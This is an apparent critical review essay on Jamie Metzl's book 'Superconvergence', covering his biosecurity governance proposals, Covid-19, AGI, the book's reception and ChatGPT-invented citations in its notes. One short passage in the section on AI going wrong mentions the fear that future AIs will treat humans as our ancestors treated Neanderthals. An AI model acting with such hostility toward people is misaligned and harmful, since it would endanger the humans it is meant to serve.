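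Metzl's case for reform does not depend on the virus having come from a laboratory. However it began, Chinese officials silenced doctors and withheld data, and the first international inquiry was weak. According to Stanford Health Policy's *5 Questions*, the Chinese government approved every member of the WHO mission that visited Wuhan in early 2021, and the mission's terms of reference did not mention a laboratory accident. The mission's report devoted 4 of its 313 pages to the possibility and called it "extremely unlikely". In his *Statement on WHO COVID-19 Wuhan Press Conference* (2021), Metzl said he was "appalled".

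Covid-19's place in a book about biotechnology depends on how the pandemic began. If it started with an animal at a market, it shows the danger of the wildlife trade and of official secrecy, but not of genetic research, and reform should begin with farms and markets. Metzl's emphasis on the laboratory also creates a diplomatic problem, because his global body would need China, whose foreign ministry spokesman attacked him by name in April 2021.

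### AI going wrong and "AGI is BS"

Metzl says much less about AI itself going wrong than about people misusing it in biology. In his interview with Hachette Book Group, he mentions the fear that future AIs will treat humans as our ancestors treated the Neanderthals, but he can imagine "many more positive" futures. He also compares AI to a child and offers the reassurance that most children grow up to be good people. That is little comfort, because children are born with some capacity for sympathy, whereas developers have to train an AI to behave well and cannot yet reliably check that they have succeeded.

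Metzl takes AI seriously as a problem for governments. His essay *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, taken from the book, opens with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling in May 2023 for an international agency to oversee the most powerful AI systems.

Since the hardback appeared, Metzl has said that "AGI is BS", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means machines that outdo humans at everything. In *Smarter machines are going to need wiser humans*, he objects that the term has no agreed scientific definition and wrongly implies that all intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. He told The Creative Penn that people can believe in AGI only if they reduce the human mind to a few analytical skills and ignore almost four billion years of "embodied evolution".

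Metzl is right that intelligence has no single scale, and AI models in late 2026 still fail at much ordinary professional work. But AGI need not mean a copy of a human being. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, quotes OpenAI's definition, which requires only that autonomous systems outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A machine could meet that definition without a body or an evolutionary past. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Metzl himself says that he and GPT-5 took two days to draft a book that would have taken him a year alone.

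His argument also conflicts with his own premise that human tools will eventually exceed the complexity of biology. The brain is part of biology, and he gives no reason for treating it as an exception. The danger also does not depend on machines surpassing people at everything. A system much better than humans at hacking or designing viruses could do great damage even if it were worse than them at other tasks.

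### Public deliberation and a new global body

Metzl describes his remedy as a "pyramid of efforts", with public education at the base, followed by shared principles, national regulation and global governance. He wants the public involved early, and Shortform says he contrasts this with the 1975 Asilomar conference. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in California to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They agreed that riskier experiments should have stricter containment, and the US government based its rules on their advice. Metzl credits them with making the research manageable, but thinks leaving scientists to regulate themselves reduced the field's legitimacy and contributed to later opposition to genetically modified food.

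His alternative has a good precedent. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents without expertise in the field to study it. After about half a year, the board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Deliberation works less well against someone like He Jiankui, who concealed his work, and half a year is far too long to deliberate during an epidemic.

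For faster action, Metzl proposes a coordinator in each country and a new body linked to the United Nations. The body would share information, align national rules and, according to Kirkus Reviews, run exercises to test the world's response to a crisis. *The essentially contested governance of synthetic biology* counts at least 20 international institutions that already have some responsibility for the misuse of biotechnology. Metzl argues that pandemics, climate change, nuclear weapons and new technologies are all global problems, and that the world has no framework for dealing with them as a group. This explains why he wants a broader body, but not why governments would give it powers that they have refused to give narrower ones.

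### What it could have done in Wuhan

Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new virus by about 3 January 2020, when the national health commission told them not to publish without permission. The genome became public on 11 January, when the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen let an Australian colleague post it online. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and they locked down Wuhan three days later. Researchers at the University of Southampton later estimated that acting one week earlier would have cut China's cases by 66%, and three weeks earlier by 95%.

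Reliable information in the first days of January could therefore have saved a great many lives. But a global body can share only the information it receives. The WHO's rules already gave countries 24 hours to answer a query about an outbreak, yet China took about two days and faced no penalty. A national coordinator in Beijing would have been a Chinese official under the same orders as everyone else. Exercises would not have solved this problem either. In October 2019 the head of China's disease-control agency took part in a coronavirus pandemic exercise that Johns Hopkins University helped run in New York.

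The body could have learned more than China chose to tell only if it had the right to enter hospitals and laboratories uninvited, question staff in private, take samples and publish the results. It would also have needed some way to punish a refusal. Nuclear inspectors have a limited version of these rights, but when they demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty that bound it. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions in such cases, but China could veto them.

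The body could have achieved more outside China. Metzl argues that by January the US government had all the information it needed for a massive response, and that President Trump undermined his own officials. If governments had already agreed on rules for testing and travel and rehearsed them together, some might have made better use of February, even if the body had no right to enter Wuhan.

### Rival powers

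The obvious objection is that rival powers will not cooperate on technologies they hope to dominate. Kirkus Reviews notes that China has made leadership in these fields a national goal and shows little regard for the consequences. Metzl replies that the rest of the world should still take a cooperative approach, and calls the task "greater than each of us but not greater than all of us", but this reply doesn't explain how to secure that cooperation. He does understand the logic of rivalry in the case of autonomous weapons. He told The Creative Penn that nobody wants them, but that if he were Ukraine's defence minister he would ask how to build the ones he needed.

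The Cold War offers some support for both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox, a disease that threatened both and that neither could gain from hiding. But the Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention. Rivals can evidently cooperate when their interests match, but biotechnology and AI offer military and commercial advantages that smallpox eradication did not.

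Recent efforts suggest that countries will accept coordination more readily than control. In May 2025 WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions and China in favour. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them, and the agreement could not open for signature without it. The agreement also denies the WHO any authority to order lockdowns or change national laws. The United States took no part in the vote and left the WHO in January 2026, so it, like China, is an obstacle to Metzl's proposal.

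Much the same has happened with AI. In the Taipei Times (2024), two members of a UN advisory body wrote that 118 countries belonged to no AI governance framework. UN members adopted a non-binding Global Digital Compact that September. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organization. The next month UN members created a regular dialogue between governments and a scientific panel on AI, which can assess and publish evidence but has no power to inspect laboratories or companies. In September 2025 the United States told the UN that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

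## How reviewers and readers judged the book

Professional reviewers liked *Superconvergence*, though they praised its account of the technology more than its politics. Kirkus Reviews (2024), a trade magazine that librarians and booksellers use to choose stock, gave it a star, its mark for books of exceptional merit, nearly three months before publication. The unsigned review calls the book clear and important, and says Metzl "capably describes" recent work in genetics and biotechnology. Its only real reservation is that the UN body he proposes would be hard to create. The star is good evidence that the book is readable and worth stocking, but it is weak evidence that Metzl is right, because the review is mostly summary, runs to fewer than 300 words and tests none of the scientific claims.

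David Shaywitz, a physician who has also worked in the drug industry, was more critical in his Wall Street Journal review, "Getting Better, Faster" (11 July 2024). He credits Metzl with "an important truth", that converging technologies are pushing people to rethink urgent problems in medicine and the environment. He calls this a compelling opportunity if people avoid catastrophes of their own making, but he doubts that patients will hand over the health data that predictive medicine needs.

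The publisher's page for Metzl's book quotes the "important truth" sentence from Shaywitz's newspaper review, but replaces its opening remark about "gauzy futurism and anodyne policy proposals" with "[In Superconvergence]". The square brackets show that the wording was changed, but not that the missing words criticized both Metzl's forecasts and his remedy. Shaywitz endorses only the observation that the technologies are converging, and the book argues a good deal more than that.

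The publisher also altered the Kirkus extract, perhaps by accident. The reviewer put "transitional moment in the story of life on Earth" in quotation marks because the phrase is Metzl's. The publisher's page omits the marks, so Metzl's view of the subject's importance appears to be the magazine's.

### The review in *Science*

The publisher's other short extract, "Erudite, optimistic, and timely", fairly reflects the review in *Science*, which is favourable almost throughout. Bownds (2024) copied the review onto his blog without the reviewer's name. The reviewer begins with the printing of the American Declaration of Independence and argues that humanity needs a comparable document, a "manifesto for life", now that people can rewrite genomes. The reviewer also agrees with Metzl that this is a critical moment in human history, and reports without objection his proposals for an international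 body free of politics and a summit to launch it.

The reviewer is also less cautious than one would expect in a scientific journal. The reviewer calls it "just a matter of time" before biology becomes a predictable engineering material, but supports this only by pointing to the progress so far. The reviewer also repeats, without questioning it, Metzl's calculation of the research time that AlphaFold saved, given in the review as 642 million years.

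The review also says that Metzl cannot support UNESCO's 1997 Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, because calling the present human genome sacred ignores its earlier versions, including those of extinct human species. But Article 3 of the declaration says that the genome "by its nature evolves" and is subject to mutation. The declaration calls the genome the heritage of humanity only in a symbolic sense, and where it mentions changes to eggs, sperm and embryos, it treats them as a matter of human dignity. Someone could accept everything Metzl says about evolution and still sign the declaration, a point the reviewer does not raise.

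The book seems to have drawn few other professional reviews. The magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) described it in a few lines without judging it. getAbstract, which sells book summaries, rates it 9 out of 10. Frank Diana recommended it on his blog, where he describes himself as "a big believer in convergence", so he was already inclined to agree with it.

### Endorsements

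Most of the praise on the publisher's page comes from endorsements, which publishers usually request before a book appears and print only if they are favourable. NetGalley, a service that gives reviewers free electronic copies, listed several of them as "Advance Praise". The Nile, an Australian bookseller, lists endorsements of Metzl's book together with extracts from reviews under the heading "Critics Review".

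Some of the endorsers know the science well. Siddhartha Mukherjee, a cancer physician who wrote a history of the gene, calls the book one of the very few absolute must-reads. Beth Shapiro, an evolutionary biologist, says it challenges readers to get involved in building the future they want. David Sinclair, a Harvard geneticist who studies ageing, calls it a page-turner. Their recommendations carry some weight because they put their reputations at risk, but none of them vouches for a particular claim.

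Other endorsers had closer ties to Metzl or to his arguments. Sanjay Gupta, a neurosurgeon and CNN's chief medical correspondent, writes that he has known Metzl for 25 years, though the shorter version of his endorsement at the top of the publisher's page omits this. Matt Ridley, a science writer, co-wrote a book on the origin of Covid-19 that took the possibility of a laboratory leak seriously, so he already shared one of Metzl's main suspicions.

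Jeremy Schwartz has the clearest commercial interest. He is the global chief investment officer of WisdomTree, an investment firm that launched a biotechnology fund in 2021, apparently the one Metzl helped set up. He calls superconvergence "an almost limitless investment opportunity", as one would expect from someone selling such a fund. Schwartz discloses in his endorsement that the firm was "excited to collaborate" with Metzl, but his praise is still closer to a business partner's recommendation than to an independent opinion.

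### Readers' ratings

Ordinary readers were more divided. In May 2026, *Superconvergence* had 310 ratings on the book-review site Goodreads, averaging 3.76 out of five. That is a little low for the site, where many books score about four. The average had hardly changed since July 2025, when it was 3.77.

| Stars | Ratings, July 2025 | Ratings, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 | 84 |
| 4 | 77 | 108 |
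| 3 | 65 | 82 |
| 2 | 23 | 32 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 234 | 310 |

About 62% of the later ratings are four or five stars, and only 12% are one or two. The revised paperback came out between the two dates, but the 76 ratings added in that period average 3.74, which is no sign that the revision improved the book. The ratings are not enough to tell whether it did, because Goodreads pools the editions and some of those readers will have read the hardback.

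The written reviews help explain the ratings, though the readers who wrote them may not be typical, and several had received free advance copies. Readers most often praise the book's breadth and clarity. One picked it up after a biotechnology conference and learned from it that the field includes fuels, building materials and farming as well as medicine. Another said it was no page-turner but gave it five stars because they could not imagine a more comprehensive and clearly written account.

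How much readers liked the book seems to depend partly on what they already knew. A reader with 25 years' experience of new technologies thought it a decent survey for newcomers but likely to bore experts, and skimmed the later part. Another gave up after the first chapter because there was too much detailed science, while a third complained of "waaay less actual science than I wanted". Even some admirers thought the book too long. The audiobook lasts about 13 hours by one listener's estimate, and another reader found the last fifth repetitive.

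### AI, Covid-19 and optimism

The most serious complaint is that the book contains too little about AI. One reader had expected an explanation of "exactly how AI accelerates biotech" and did not get it. An advance reader on NetGalley called the coverage of AI sketchy, and a third suspected that AI was included because it was fashionable. Some readers disagreed, including a physicist who found the discussion of AI particularly intriguing. But the weakness is real, because several of Metzl's best examples, such as Victoria Gray's gene-editing treatment, owe almost nothing to AI and don't explain why it belongs in the title.

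Metzl's treatment of Covid-19 irritated more readers. One played the audiobook at one and a half times normal speed to get through it, complaining that Metzl had worked a Wuhan laboratory into every chapter. Another described the last hundred pages as a rant about the laboratory and the need for a UN authority. A more sympathetic reader thought that Metzl dwells on the pandemic to show what can happen when research goes wrong. That is a reasonable purpose, but one thorough chapter would have been enough. A reader writing in January 2026 found it confusing that Metzl blames China and then, a page later, calls on the world to work together.

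Another advance reader on NetGalley, who gave the book four stars, thought it too optimistic in places. Metzl suggests that the United States may improve its health care as it sees other countries get better results for less money. The reader objected that other countries have long done so and Americans have not followed. The objection is also useful beyond health care, since Metzl often treats evidence of a better way as though it were enough to make governments adopt it.

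Some of the criticism is unsound. A three-star review faults Metzl for not asking whether genetically modified food causes chronic illness, and points to lower rates of illness in Europe, where people eat less of it. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine compared disease in North America with disease in the United Kingdom and western Europe, and found no pattern that genetically modified food would explain. The same reviewer makes a stronger point in saying that Metzl should have discussed the damage done by mining lithium and cobalt for electric car batteries.

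### A self-taught author

Readers also disagree about Metzl's qualifications, given his lack of scientific training. One told others to study his career before starting the book because it shows he is "eminently qualified". Another, who works in precision medicine, enjoyed his lateral thinking but called his credibility "spurious at best" and advised laypeople to "remember the source".

The second reader supports the charge with an example, writing that Metzl is too optimistic about AI in genetics. Genetics specialists, the reader says, do not rely on AI to decide whether a variant is harmful, and its predictions are often wrong. This is partly right, though laboratories do give such predictions some weight. A writer outside the field could easily be impressed by the number of variants that AlphaMissense covers and overlook how cautiously clinics use its ratings.

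Metzl is open about being entirely self-taught. He told The Creative Penn that he said so at the start of a talk to 300 leading scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and asked them to raise a hand if they heard a mistake. He also argues that science now moves so fast that a disciplined way to keep learning matters more than what someone learned for a doctorate 30 years ago. His own method is to read large numbers of scientific papers and ask where their findings might lead.

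He has a point about old knowledge. A biologist who stopped reading in 1995 would know nothing of CRISPR, and nobody has a doctorate in everything the book covers. But specialists keep reading, and their training also teaches them to judge a study, such as whether it was large enough or had a proper comparison group. That skill does not go out of date. A reader at home usually cannot correct an author the way 300 scientists can correct a speaker, so the advice to consult other sources is sensible whatever one thinks of Metzl.

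Reviewers and readers disagreed about Metzl's proposals for governance. Kirkus commends the path he sets out as based on his experience and expertise. Shaywitz, however, calls them "anodyne policy proposals," and several readers found the closing chapters vague or tedious. One complained that the final lecture on policy was too high-level to show what anyone should do next. Metzl's lack of a biology degree cannot explain this weakness, since his professional experience is in government and foreign policy.

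### The invented citations

The hardback's notes give readers a more practical reason to be careful. When Metzl cited an academic paper, he put only its web address in the note and left his research assistant to write the full reference. The assistant got a list from ChatGPT that looked perfect, and only later did Metzl notice that half of it was invented. He says fixing it took ten times as long.

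ChatGPT could not open web pages at first. When given a paper's address, it produced a plausible author, title and journal by predicting what text was likely to follow. The format was right even where the content was false, so the mistakes were easy to miss.

An invented reference would not mean that Metzl had invented the claim. By his account, he started from a real paper, and the error came later, when the assistant had the address converted. This is much less serious than asking a chatbot for evidence and printing whatever it returns, but in either case readers can't use the note to check the claim.

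Readers can partly check whether invented references remain in the printed hardback by looking up ten notes at random. If half the notes were false, all ten would lead to real papers only about once in a thousand tries. If one note in 20 were false, this would happen about 60% of the time. A quick check can therefore rule out widespread invention but not a few false notes. A reader who wants to rely on a particular claim has to look up its note and confirm that the paper supports the claim, because even a correctly formatted note may cite a paper that doesn't.

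The paperback is probably the safer edition for checking references. Metzl used AI for its references too, but he supplied all the details and asked it only to format them, so there was much less for it to make up. If a title in the hardback's notes can't be found, readers can search for the finding itself, since the real paper may well exist under another title.
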